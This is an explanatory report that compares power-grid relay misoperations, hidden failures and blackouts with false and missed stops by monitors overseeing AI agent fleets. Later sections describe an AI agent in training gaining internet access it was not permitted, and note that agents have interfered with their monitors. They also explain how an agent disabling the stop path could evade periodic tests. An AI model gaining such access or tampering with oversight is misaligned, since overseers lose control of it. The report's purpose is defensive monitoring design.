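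Misoperations per piece of equipment are easier to compare with an agent fleet. In 2024 WECC counted 214 misoperations on 8,022 lines, transformers and other elements, or about one per element every 37 years. A relay that checked its readings once per cycle of the alternating current would make about 70 billion checks in that time, though the checks are far from independent because readings a sixtieth of a second apart are usually almost the same. The average agent in the example fleet has a false stop every day, roughly 14,000 times as often as the average element misoperates.

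The two systems differ just as much in the share of stops that are correct. About 94 of every 100 protection operations on the grid are correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the fleet's stops. To match the grid's 5.6% misoperation rate while still catching nine harmful actions a day, the fleet's monitor could make only about one false stop every two days, or one per 1.9 million harmless actions. It now makes one per thousand.

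Requiring two of three monitors to agree before a stop could greatly reduce the share of stops that are wrong. About 24% would be wrong if the monitors erred independently, but 91% would be if they shared a tenth of their false alarms.

### Most misoperations are unnecessary trips

Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied the reports for the US Department of Energy and found, in *NERC MISOPS*, that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. WECC's figures agree. The three groups of causes in this table account for 150 of its 214 misoperations in 2024:

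| Cause | Unnecessary trip during a fault | Unnecessary trip without a fault | Failed or slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in settings, logic or design | 70 | 25 | 9 |
| Relay failures | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Communication failures | 4 | 12 | 0 |

Of the 150, 141 (94%) were unnecessary trips. WECC attributes the imbalance in settings errors to engineers' general preference for dependability (tripping when there is a fault) over security (not tripping when there is no need). Opportunity must also contribute, since a relay can trip needlessly at any time but can fail to trip only when there is a fault.

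The table also shows that broken relays mostly cause unnecessary trips when there is no fault on the grid, while wrong settings mostly cause them during a fault elsewhere. By then the grid is already losing equipment and is least able to withstand losing more.

Failures to trip and slow trips are rarer but usually worse. WECC had six during faults in the fourth quarter of 2025, more than usual, and planned to look into them.

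A plain count gives every misoperation equal weight, so NERC also scores each one's impact from about 0.3 to 1, based on voltage, equipment, cause and category. An unknown cause raises the score because the owner can't prevent a repeat. In 2024 ReliabilityFirst recorded a score of 0.94 when protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, because of a mistake workers had left behind after a job.

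### Causes

Wrong settings caused 88 of WECC's misoperations in 2024, or 41%. Relay failures caused 14%. Mistakes left behind by workers and faults in the circuits that carry measurements to the relay each caused 8%, and communication failures caused 7%. WECC classes 32% of the total as component failures and 57% as human error, which covers mistakes in settings, logic and design as well as those left behind by workers.

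From 2020 to 2024, human performance accounted for 39% of ReliabilityFirst's misoperations, components for 44%, and unknown or other causes for 17%. *NERC MISOPS* attributed about a quarter of misoperations across the continent to wrong settings and another quarter to relay and communication failures together. Human error accounts for a large share in all three sources, but WECC's 57% should not be applied to the whole grid.

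Settings errors in WECC's region rose 60%, from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, while the overall misoperation rate fell to a five-year low. WECC suggests that engineers may be unfamiliar with configuring new digital relays and that utilities have lost experienced staff. All the settings, logic and design errors were on digital relays, though WECC points out that most relays are now digital.

An agent monitor's settings include its thresholds, written instructions and list of permitted actions. A company that investigates only crashes and software bugs would overlook errors in these settings, the equivalent of WECC's largest category. WECC recommends using standard templates for settings and reviewing them whenever the system around them changes. For a monitor, that would mean reviewing the thresholds when the company gives its agents a new tool or model.

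### How owners correct misoperations

The reports feed statistics, but a separate standard called PRC-004 obliges owners to fix the problem. Under NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the full title of that standard, the cycle runs as follows:

1. **Investigate.** After its protection causes a breaker to operate, the owner has 120 days to determine whether that was a misoperation. The same applies when people had to step in because protection failed.
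2. **Plan a correction.** Once the owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan.
3. **Check elsewhere.** Within the same 60 days, the owner evaluates whether the plan applies to its other protection systems, including those at other locations.
4. **Carry out the plan.** The owner keeps the plan up to date until the work is complete.

An owner may instead declare that a correction is beyond its control or would not improve reliability, and explain why.

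When a relay fails to trip, backup protection has to clear the fault. If the backup belongs to another company, that company must notify the owner of the protection that should have acted, and the owner must then investigate. If investigations started only from the relay that failed, failures to trip would be easy to overlook, because that relay did nothing.

The deadline for a corrective action plan starts only when the relay's owner finds the cause of the misoperation. In Texas, owners could not explain 17% of the misoperations in 2025, and Texas RE reports that the number of unexplained cases is still growing. Owners had completed or begun corrective action for about 70% of the year's misoperations.

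Equipment can also misoperate again before its owner has fixed it, and these repeats helped raise the Northeast's count in 2024. ReliabilityFirst blames some repeats on owners who rush to restore power and put equipment back in service without properly diagnosing the problem.

### Evidence that correction works

The best evidence comes from ReliabilityFirst, where misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. That drop is probably too large to be explained by the weather. Staff there believe it was helped by quarterly reviews, in which protection engineers go through the reports and send back comments. But owners were also updating old protection designs during those years, and the figures don't separate the two effects. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) also credits joint work with industry for its decade-long decline, but it has no comparison group either.

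MRO met individually with the owners responsible for about 80% of its misoperations over five years. Bernhagen describes these meetings as part of its 2025 work, so they can't explain the low rate in 2024, and the projected rate for 2025 is no lower than 2024's.

PRC-004 has not prevented increases either. The misoperation rate in Texas rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 6.0% in 2025. NERC concludes from the slow national decline that the work to reduce misoperations is effective. That seems likely for the work as a whole, but the figures do not show how much of the decline is due to PRC-004.

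The quality of the reports limits what anyone can learn from them. ReliabilityFirst's reviewers often ask for corrections that owners decline to make, and some owners find the cause later but forget to update the entry. Misoperation rates are also of little use for working out how to fix a relay. A working group at NERC (2026) has been preparing an annual report that would examine individual events in depth for protection engineers, and planned to publish the first by the end of 2026.

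### False interventions by AI monitors

AI companies do not appear to have a shared register like NERC's. Published figures come mostly from the companies' own tests and often use the other denominator. Anthropic's 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked. Converting it into a grid-style rate would require knowing how often users' agents overstep. In the example fleet, the classifier would make 4,000 false stops a day and only about 8 correct ones.

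Companies have acknowledged false interventions in deployed products, usually without saying how many there were. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it warned that its filters for weapons-related content sometimes flagged normal conversations. Users whose conversation was interrupted could continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it had cut these false positives tenfold since first describing the filters, but users cannot tell from that ratio how many interruptions remained.

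OpenAI did something similar in early 2026 with Codex, its coding agent. If automated systems detected a possible cybersecurity risk, OpenAI could reroute the user's requests to a less capable model. Its documentation warned that this might happen to people doing legitimate security work. Rerouting disrupts work less than stopping it, but can be harder to count because a user who gets a worse answer may not realise that a monitor was involved.

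The two cases show that deployed safety systems interfere with legitimate work often enough for companies to warn users and offer a workaround, though neither involves a monitor halting an agent partway through a task.

The new AI safety laws are unlikely to fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers:

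- death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or tampering with it
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A missed stop could lead to an incident of this kind, but an ordinary false stop would not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but is also aimed at critical safety incidents, so it would probably leave out false stops too. Both laws address severe harm, and neither would produce the routine counts of errors and operations that NERC uses to calculate a rate.

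### A register for the example fleet

The company running the example fleet could keep its own register, using the same categories as the grid. Stopping an agent because of another agent's harmful action would count as an unnecessary stop during an incident. Stopping an agent after it had deleted 21 files, when the monitor should have acted at the first, would count as a slow stop. The company could also borrow the idea of an impact score, so that a false stop in the middle of a database move counts for more than one that only forces a retry.

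It could not copy PRC-004's case-by-case investigations. At 1,009 stops a day, the fleet would have about 368,000 a year, 19 times the number of protection operations on the entire North American grid. Staff can spend five minutes on each stop, as in the earlier example, but not days or weeks.

The company could investigate the common causes of false stops instead of each stop separately. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 daily false stops come from one badly worded instruction that makes a monitor treat the deletion of temporary files as an attack. A single investigation and correction would prevent all 400. The company would then do what PRC-004 requires of grid owners and look for the same wording in its other monitors.

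Missed stops are harder to find, because the fleet may have nothing like the backup relay that has to clear a fault when the first relay fails. At the middle setting, the monitor misses about one harmful action a day among some 999,000 that it allows. If staff checked a random 1,000 of these a day, they would find a harmful one about once in three years. They would do better to focus on actions that scored just below the threshold and to trace complaints, refunds and restored files back to the agent responsible.

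## Hidden failures: defects that appear only under stress

Grid owners report a defect in protection only after it has caused a misoperation, and by then it may be years old. Phadke, Thorp and their colleagues called such a defect a hidden failure, which their collaborator Surachet Tamronglak defined as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect equipment as a direct result of some other switching event. Phadke adds in *Hidden failures in electric power systems* that these failures go unnoticed because they cause no discernible change in the network. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, includes unsuitable settings and wrong connections among hidden failures, as well as broken parts.

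Engineers disagree about whether a relay that fails to trip can have a hidden failure. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000) generally excludes that case because backup protection will eventually clear the fault. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) includes it when the backup disconnects extra equipment. The broader definition suits AI monitors better because an agent fleet may have no backup.

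### A stuck timer on a backup relay

Elizondo de la Garza works through the example of a distance relay that also backs up the lines beyond its own. In the earlier example, a 40-ohm line runs from substation A, where the relay is, to substation B. A second line of 50 ohms continues from B to C. The relay trips immediately on any reading below 32 ohms. It also has a detector, called zone 3, that reaches 100 ohms, which is the 40 ohms of its own line plus 120% of the next one. Zone 3 has a timer, typically of about a second, so that the relays on line B–C can act first.

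1. **The defect.** The timer's contacts stick in the closed position, as if the second had already run out.
2. **Ordinary days.** The trip circuit needs both the timer contact and the detector contact to close. The relay normally reads about 400 ohms, so the detector contact stays open and nothing happens. A fault on line A–B would not reveal the defect either, because the relay ought to trip for that.
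3. **The nearby fault.** Lightning strikes line B–C, 30 ohms beyond B. The relay at A reads 70 ohms and its zone 3 detector closes, as it should.
4. **The wrong trip.** The relays on B–C clear the fault in about 67 milliseconds. But the relay at A has no working delay, so it trips too, and the grid loses two lines instead of one.

A hidden failure disconnects a second line next to the one already lost, where the grid has just become weaker. The spare capacity that covers the loss of one major line may not cover the loss of two neighbouring lines at once.

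If the contact for the immediate trip sticks closed, the relay disconnects the line at once and the owner discovers the defect. The timer defect stays hidden because it satisfies only one of the two conditions required for a trip.

The example fleet's voting rule can similarly hide a defect. Suppose the company stops an action when two of its three monitors flag it, and a bug makes one monitor approve everything. The company then stops an action only if both of the other monitors flag it. If the monitors' errors are independent, missed harmful actions rise from 0.28 to 1.9 a day, while false stops fall from three to one. Staff who track only false stops would think the system had improved.

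Logging each monitor's votes separately could reveal the bug. A working monitor flags about 1,000 actions a day, or seven every ten minutes. If flags arrive at random, the chance that it flags nothing in a given ten-minute period is about one in 1,100, so this would happen roughly once a week.

### Signals sent only in an emergency

Barnes and colleagues compare two ways of linking the relays at the ends of a line. Each relay can detect faults somewhat beyond the far end, so it needs information from the other relay to distinguish faults on the line from faults past it. In a blocking scheme, the relay nearer to an outside fault sends a signal that keeps the other from tripping. The channel carries no signal the rest of the time, so a failed channel looks the same as an idle one.

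In an unblocking scheme, each relay sends a continuous tone that restrains the other, and changes the tone when it detects a fault in the direction of the line. If the channel breaks, the tone disappears, so the relays can detect the loss at once. Other defects can still stay hidden, such as a receiver stuck on the signal that permits a trip.

A communication channel that nobody had turned on contributed to an outage in the western United States on 21 October 1995. When a fault hit one line, the channel should have carried a blocking signal to a relay on a neighbouring line. Without the signal, the relay disconnected the second line. Further outages followed, and customers lost 637 megawatts of supply, according to Elizondo de la Garza.

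### Regions of vulnerability

A hidden failure's region of vulnerability is the part of the grid where a disturbance would expose it. For the stuck zone 3 timer, the region covers the 60 ohms beyond B, which is all of line B–C and a little of what lies past C. Zone 2, the relay's shorter backup zone, typically reaches past B by 20% of the first line's impedance. If only the zone 2 timer stuck, the region would cover 8 ohms.

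A defect tends to stay hidden longer when its region is smaller. Suppose each 50-ohm line has two faults a year, spread evenly along its length. An owner who relies on faults to reveal defects would then discover the zone 3 defect after about five months on average, when it causes a wrong trip, and the zone 2 defect after about three years.

A region of vulnerability can cover practically the whole grid. Some relays disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls too low, and a defect in one of these relays has such a region because frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid. Elizondo de la Garza therefore prefers the term "condition of vulnerability". That term also fits AI monitors, whose defects may appear only during heavy traffic or when an agent uses a new tool.

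Tamronglak's dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), proposed a vulnerability index to rank the regions by importance. An engineer simulates disturbances inside each region and measures how stable the grid is afterwards. A relay whose wrong trip would destabilise the grid gets a high index, and the owner inspects it first. The dangerous combinations are rare, so the Oak Ridge researchers used importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they would occur and then corrects for the change. Thorp and others later used hidden failures to model how cascades spread.

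### Where the 75% figure comes from

*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, by Phadke and Thorp, reports that relays were involved "in one way or another" in about 75% of major disturbances, citing a study of significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 through 1988. Writers on hidden failures often repeat this figure, but it could include relays that started a disturbance, made it worse, or even worked exactly as set. Phadke and Thorp call a hidden defect exposed by another disturbance a common scenario, which is a much weaker claim than saying that hidden defects played a part in 75% of disturbances.

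Tamronglak, Horowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Anatomy of power system blackouts*, wrote only that protection failures contributed to "a large proportion" of blackouts. Elizondo (2003), in *A Methodology to Assess and Rank the Effects of Hidden Failures*, made a stronger claim, that hidden failures specifically contributed to 70–80% of wide-area disturbances. Barnes and colleagues use the 70% figure for a different measure, the share of double equipment losses that relay misoperations cause.

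In a letter covered by Power Magazine's *NERC*, NERC called protection a causal factor in nearly 45% of disturbances of category two or higher in 2007, but also said that protection had contributed to every major disturbance since 1965. The two figures probably differ because of what counts as a major disturbance and what counts as a contribution. Relays disconnect equipment in almost any large blackout, so a loose enough definition of contribution would give a figure near 100% even if no relay were defective.

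The 75% figure is reasonable evidence that protection plays a part in most large disturbances. It does not measure the share that hidden defects caused, and it covers five years in the 1980s, when digital relays were still new.

### The 1965 Northeast blackout

A correct setting can become a defect even if no one changes it. The blackout of 9 November 1965, which affected more than thirty million people according to EBSCO's *Power Failure Blacks Out New York City and the Northeast*, began when a backup relay at the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric station on the Niagara River signaled a circuit breaker to open. EBSCO instead attributes the start to a fault in the breaker.

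Five lines carried power north from Beck towards Toronto. In 1956 a breaker on one of them failed to open during a fault, and the station lost all its generation. The owner, Ontario Hydro, reviewed its backup protection, and in January 1963 it modified the relays to detect more distant faults. This required the relays to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the lines could carry. The lines carried far less than 375 megawatts at the time, so the setting caused no trouble.

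By November 1965, problems at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more power, and winter demand was rising. The flow on one line averaged 356 megawatts. At 5:16 p.m. a normal fluctuation raised the flow to the setting of the line's relay, which disconnected the line. Its power moved onto the other four lines, exceeded their relays' settings, and tripped them all in under three seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving customers around Toronto then surged into New York State, whose transmission system could not carry it and broke apart.

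Ontario Hydro officials said afterwards that the system's operators had not known about the 375-megawatt setting. Elizondo de la Garza classifies the relay as a hidden failure caused by human negligence because its setting had become outdated. Growth in the load was enough to expose it, without a short circuit.

The danger began before any line reached 375 megawatts. If the five lines shared a total load of 1,500 megawatts equally, each carried 300, and losing one would put 375 on each of the other four. Above that total load, a lightning strike on any one line could have disconnected all five, even though every line was operating within its capacity.

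### South Australia in 2016

The blackout in South Australia on 28 September 2016 involved limits that the grid operator did not know about. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the operator's investigation, describes two tornadoes that damaged three transmission lines at almost the same time. The resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes.

Wind turbines can stay connected through a brief voltage dip, but eight of the nine wind farms that later cut their output had a protection setting that allowed only a set number of dips in two minutes. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO's finding that all the wind farms online stayed connected through the faults until they reached a pre-set limit. The nine farms then reduced their output by 456 megawatts in under seven seconds.

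Power from the neighbouring state of Victoria made up the difference until the flow on the main link grew large enough for a protection scheme to disconnect it. The disconnection left South Australia about 1,000 megawatts short of its 1,826 megawatts of demand. The whole state, some 850,000 customers, lost power.

AEMO's modelling indicates that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating. AEMO concluded that access to correct technical information about grid equipment was critical. It also found that the largest plausible loss of generation in high winds was greater than it had assumed. Changing the turbines' settings took a short time once people knew about the problem.

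The turbines handled single voltage dips well, so engineers would have had to test several in quick succession to find the limit. An alert system for AI agents could have a similar limit, such as a cap on messages per minute, and still pass every test that uses a single alert.

### What self-testing relays find and miss

Digital relays test themselves, and they avoid some of the older defects altogether. They have no mechanical timer to stick, for example. Barnes and colleagues list further defects that a digital relay can detect if it has a supervisory system, and several that it would still miss:

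| Can be found | Likely to be missed |
|---|---|
| No signal from a current or voltage sensor | A shorted sensor on a transformer's neutral connection while the three phases are nearly balanced |
| A sensor wired backwards | Shorted contacts on a circuit breaker |
| A trip-permitting signal that never stops | A reach or sensitivity set wrongly |
| | A protection scheme unsuited to the equipment |

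A self-test can confirm that a relay follows its settings, but not that the settings are correct. In August 1992, firefighters in California sprayed two burning palm trees near a transmission line, and the water caused a short circuit. The relays that guard against a stuck breaker should have waited 167 milliseconds before opening the neighbouring breakers, but someone had set them to wait only 25. A breaker typically takes about 60 milliseconds to open, so the relays acted before even a healthy one could finish. They cut the city of Burbank's links to the grid, and customers lost 739 megawatts of supply. A self-test would have missed the error because theiming would have matched the 25-millisecond setting.

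Inspections can introduce wrong settings as well as catch them. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures, because technicians may not restore the original settings when they finish.

Another method uses real disturbances as tests. A supervisory system can record the relay's internal state during every nearby fault and compare it with measurements from other equipment, which may reveal a wrong setting before it causes a bad trip. But the comparison may miss a faulty sensor if the relay and the other equipment share it. After each real incident, the company running the example fleet could similarly check what every monitor recorded, including those that were not needed to stop the agent.

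Self-tests also miss defects on the output side, after the relay has made its decision. In April 1988, snow and freezing rain cut Hydro-Québec off from a 3,200-megawatt power station. A protection scheme sent an order to disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance, but a faulty contact in the control centre kept the order from reaching the computers that shed load. The entire system blacked out, losing 18,500 megawatts.

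### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

OpenAI also had a problem between detection and disconnection. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). No automatic shutdown followed, and someone ended the run by hand another two and a half hours later. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report by 吴 (2026) for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, gives the same times.

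OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, although 吴 reports that the company considered the incident less severe than earlier ones. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that it was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger monitoring and containment in August.

TechSpot writes that the automatic shutdown "failed to happen", which suggests that OpenAI had one and expected it to work. 吴 mentions only the manual stop. If an automatic shutdown existed and did not act, it had a hidden failure much like Hydro-Québec's. If OpenAI had set up nothing to stop this run automatically, the design had a gap. A full rehearsal could have revealed either problem.

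In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes both assumptions. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection did not end the run. According to TechSpot's timeline, the agent ran for about 168 minutes after it gained access, and instant detection would have shortened that by only 15 minutes.

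An agent in the example fleet would take about 10 actions in those first 15 minutes and another 106 before the manual stop. The company would gain far more from a faster stop than from a faster alert. After this incident, OpenAI published its account of the 35-second central switch.

### Testing the path from alert to stop

The example fleet's stop path might run from the monitor to an alert service, then to a program with permission to end an agent's session, and finally to the computer running the agent. Each part may pass its own team's tests even though the alert service sends messages to an address that the next program no longer reads. The company therefore needs to test the whole path by having a test agent take a harmless action that the monitor should flag, then checking that the agent has stopped. The evidence should come from outside the stop path, such as a database log showing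 no further requests from that agent.

The company's false stops already provide part of this test. With a single monitor, the fleet makes about 1,009 stops a day, so a break in the ordinary path would show up within minutes, as a break in a continuous tone does. But a command to halt the whole fleet might go unused for years. Suppose defects that disable this command appear at random, at a rate of λ a year, and only a test reveals them. If the company tests the command every *T* years, it is broken roughly λ*T*/2 of the time. At about one defect a year, testing every three months leaves it broken about 12% of the time, and testing weekly about 1%.

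A test on a quiet morning can also give the wrong result. The fleet normally takes 11.6 actions a second. Suppose the monitor can review 20 a second, and an outage elsewhere makes the agents retry everything, doubling their rate to 23.1. The backlog then grows by about three actions a second. After half an hour, nearly 5,700 are waiting, and a new harmful action waits almost five minutes for review. An agent working at double speed takes six or seven more actions in that time. The company should therefore run its test at the busiest hour or under simulated traffic, with many alerts arriving together. It should also repeat the test as the fleet grows, because a monitor sized for 1,000 agents may be too slow for 2,000, just as a 375-megawatt setting that was harmless in 1963 was dangerous by 1965.

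These tests carry some risk. Halting all 1,000 agents to see whether the command works could interrupt a database migration. The company could rehearse first on a copy of the fleet, then on a small group of real agents doing work that is safe to interrupt. Afterwards, someone should compare the live settings with the approved ones, in case the test left a monitor switched off.

### When agents interfere with their monitors

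AI agents have sometimes interfered with the systems meant to oversee them, whereas a power line cannot alter its relay. This weakens the comparison with hidden failures, because the comparison depends on defects in the monitor arising independently of the danger it guards against.

Suppose tests find the fleet's stop path broken 1% of the time. If the defects are accidents unrelated to what the agents are doing, about 1% of harmful actions will occur while the path is broken. But if an agent disables the path before doing harm, the path could be broken for nearly all of that agent's harmful actions and still pass 99% of its tests, because the tests would measure its condition only when no agent had a reason to tamper with it.

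Testing remains worthwhile because accidental defects still occur, but it has to be combined with limits on what agents can access. Agents should have no permission to change the monitors, their settings or the stop path, and each monitor's votes should be recorded on a system the agents cannot write to. Defects also need a different response. An engineer can repair a relay's silent channel without suspecting the power line, but if one of the fleet's monitors flags nothing for ten minutes, staff should check what the agents have been doing as well as the monitor itself.

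## Coordinating several monitors over the same agents

Several relays can usually detect the same fault, and several monitors may watch the same agent. Even if they all work as configured, they can do harm when the wrong one acts first. Grid engineers prevent this by coordinating the relays' reach and delay.

### Distance zones

In the earlier example, a relay at substation A protects a 40-ohm line to B, and a 50-ohm line continues from B to C. Typical settings for its three zones would be:

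| Zone | Reach | Ohms from A | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of its own line | 32 | None |
| 2 | 120% of its own line | 48 | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | Its own line plus 120% of the next | 100 | 1 second |

Practice varies. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America, gives a range of one to two seconds for zone 3.

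The zones overlap to allow for measurement error. Zone 1 stops 8 ohms short of B. Zone 2 extends beyond B, so it still covers the whole line if the relay reads up to 20% too high. A second relay at B faces the other way and has its own zone 1, so both ends trip immediately for a fault in the middle 60% of the line. For a fault nearer one end, the far relay waits 0.4 seconds unless the two relays can communicate.

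The delay has to be long enough for protection nearer the fault to finish. The relay and breaker on line B–C need about 67 milliseconds, or 220 if a breaker sticks. A 400-millisecond delay at A leaves a margin of 180 milliseconds in the slower case.

Engineers have to choose reach and delay together. Suppose the line beyond B were only 8 ohms long. Zone 1 of the relay at B would cover the first 6.4 ohms, while zone 2 of the relay at A would cover all 8. A fault in the last 1.6 ohms would start a 0.4-second timer at both A and B. The relays would trip at about the same time and disconnect a healthy line along with the faulty one. To prevent this, engineers could lengthen the zone 2 delay at A to about 0.7 seconds or shorten the zone's reach, though a shorter reach would leave less room for measurement error.

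Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems*, describe an ideal relay as one that would trip if the fault were in its own region, or if the fault were in its neighbour's region and the neighbour had failed to trip. A real relay has no information about the exact position of the fault or what its neighbour has done. The delay makes up for this, because a fault that is still there after 0.4 seconds is probably one that the neighbour failed to clear.

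### Inverse-time delays

An overcurrent relay can use a delay that gets shorter as the current gets larger. A standard formula for the delay in seconds is

*t* = *TMS* × 0.14 / ((*I*/*Is*)^0.02 − 1)

Here *I* is the current, *Is* is the setting above which the relay starts timing, and the time multiplier *TMS* stretches or shrinks the whole curve.

Suppose a short circuit draws 4,000 amperes through two relays in series. The downstream relay, nearer the fault, has a setting of 400 amperes and a *TMS* of 0.1. The current is ten times its setting, and 10^0.02 is 1.0471, so the relay trips in 0.1 × 0.14 / 0.0471, or about 0.30 seconds.

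The upstream relay supplies more customers and is set to 800 amperes, so the same current is only five times its setting. With a *TMS* of 1 it would take 0.14 / 0.0327, or 4.28 seconds. The engineer wants it to wait 0.3 seconds longer than the downstream relay, to allow time for the downstream breaker to open and for timing errors in both relays. It should therefore take 0.6 seconds in total, which requires a *TMS* of 0.6 / 4.28, or about 0.14.

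The margin of 0.3 seconds holds only at 4,000 amperes:

| Fault current | Downstream trip | Upstream trip | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 A | 0.43 s | 1.06 s | 0.63 s |
| 4,000 A | 0.30 s | 0.60 s | 0.30 s |
| 4,600 A | 0.28 s | 0.55 s | 0.27 s |
| 8,000 A | 0.23 s | 0.42 s | 0.19 s |

A new power station nearby can raise the fault current and reduce the margin, even if nobody changes either relay. Solar panels and batteries cause a different problem, because they can send power from the edge of the grid back towards the substation. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary overcurrent relays depend on fault current always exceeding normal current and being highest near the fault, and that both conditions may stop being true.

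### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees and tripped, which pushed their power onto other lines. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although there was no fault. The flow of power was so heavy that the relay's impedance reading had dropped into zone 3.

The zone with the longest reach is the most exposed to this error. If the voltage on the example line fell to 80% of normal, or 160,000 volts, a current of 1,600 amperes would bring the reading down to 100 ohms and start the zone 3 timer. Zone 1 would not trip below 5,000 amperes. (Real relays also use the angle between voltage and current, which helps to tell load from faults.)

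The timer was little help. When a neighbouring line has a fault, a nearer relay normally clears it within a fraction of a second, and the zone 3 relay resets. No relay would clear a heavy load, so the timer ran out.

Zone 3 relays disconnected another thirteen important lines in the next five minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force includes in that count lines disconnected by several zone 2 relays in Michigan, which engineers had set to reach far past the end of their lines and trip with no intentional delay. All of these relays worked according to their settings.

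The Task Force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. It estimated that without them, each line might have carried its overload for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below it. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. With an extra 15 minutes to an hour, operators might have recognised the problem and cut power to some customers to keep it on for the rest. Nobody can know whether they would have, since they had missed earlier signs of trouble that afternoon.

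### The 2011 Southwest blackout

On 8 September 2011, a chain of automatic disconnections blacked out San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico. A joint inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reconstructed the sequence (FERC/NERC, 2012). The last column of the table gives the current on the five lines that connected San Diego to the grid in the north.

| Time | Event | Current from the north |
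|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Relays correctly clear a fault on a major line from Arizona | 5,900 A |
| 15:28:16 | Two transformers in the Coachella Valley trip on overload | 6,600 A |
| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips on overload | 7,200 A |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay disconnects a line near El Centro | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme disconnects generators in Mexico | 9,500 A |
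| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme disconnects the S Line itself | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The separation scheme cuts all five lines | 0 A |

San Diego and its neighbours could not generate enough power for themselves, and within 17 seconds about 2.7 million customers had none.

The last three rows involve two automatic schemes. The S Line scheme protected a transformer at El Centro from overload. The separation scheme disconnected San Diego from the north if the current on the five lines stayed above 8,000 amperes. When the S Line scheme disconnected 432 megawatts of generation that San Diego was relying on, it added 1,100 amperes to the five lines. The transformer was at 38% of its normal rating at the time.

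The S Line scheme did harm by disconnecting generators before it disconnected the line. According to the inquiry's simulations, if it had disconnected only the line, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amperes. San Diego would probably have kept its power. If the S Line scheme had done nothing, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes and the separation scheme would still have acted.

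Southern California Edison had never studied how its separation scheme would interact with other protection. It had classified the scheme as a "safety net" and believed safety nets did not need study. The inquiry found that, without the scheme, the grid around San Diego would have survived with minor overloads. It also found that an accidental activation could black out San Diego whenever demand exceeded 3,500 megawatts, as it had for 851 hours in 2010.

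The relay settings also left operators too little time to respond. The two Coachella Valley transformers had an emergency rating of 110% of normal, and their relays tripped at 127%. Losing the line from Arizona pushed them to 130%, and inverse-time relays disconnected both within 39 seconds. Operators elsewhere thought they had 30 minutes to reduce the flow into San Diego, and none of them had an alarm for the 8,000-ampere limit. The Ramon transformer's owner had mistakenly set its relay at 207% of normal instead of 120%, which kept the transformer in service for about four more minutes. The owner later corrected the setting, and the inquiry said this correction made a future cascade more likely.

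### Rules for loadability and coordination

NERC's standard PRC-023 addresses the zone 3 relay error of 2003 by requiring owners to set relays so that they do not limit how much power a line can carry. Owners can choose among thirteen criteria. Under the first, a line's relays must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. Owners must check this at 85% of normal voltage, because low voltage also reduces the impedance reading.

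Suppose the example line is rated at 1,000 amperes. At 1,500 amperes and 170,000 volts the relay reads 113 ohms, so a zone 3 reach of 100 ohms passes. If the rating were 1,200 amperes, the reading would be 94 ohms, and the owner would have to shorten the reach, reshape the zone or meet another criterion. Applying the criteria is evidently not simple. NERC published worked examples in March 2025, and its guidance on how to use them was still awaiting approval in July 2026.

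PRC-023 already existed in 2011 and had a similar rule for transformers. A 150% limit would have kept the Coachella Valley transformers in service after the first line tripped. But one side of each transformer was below 100 kilovolts, so their owner did not class them as part of the high-voltage grid that the standard covered.

NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults* (PRC-027) covers relays that must work together. Before an owner changes a setting where its equipment connects to another company's, it must send the proposed setting to that company. The other company must reply with any coordination problems, and the owner must address them before using the setting. At least every six years, the owner must also either repeat its coordination study or compare fault currents with a baseline. If it compares fault currents, it must do a new study wherever they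 have changed by 15% or more. In the example above, a 15% rise reduces the margin between the two relays from 0.30 to 0.27 seconds, so the rule would require a new study while most of the margin remains.

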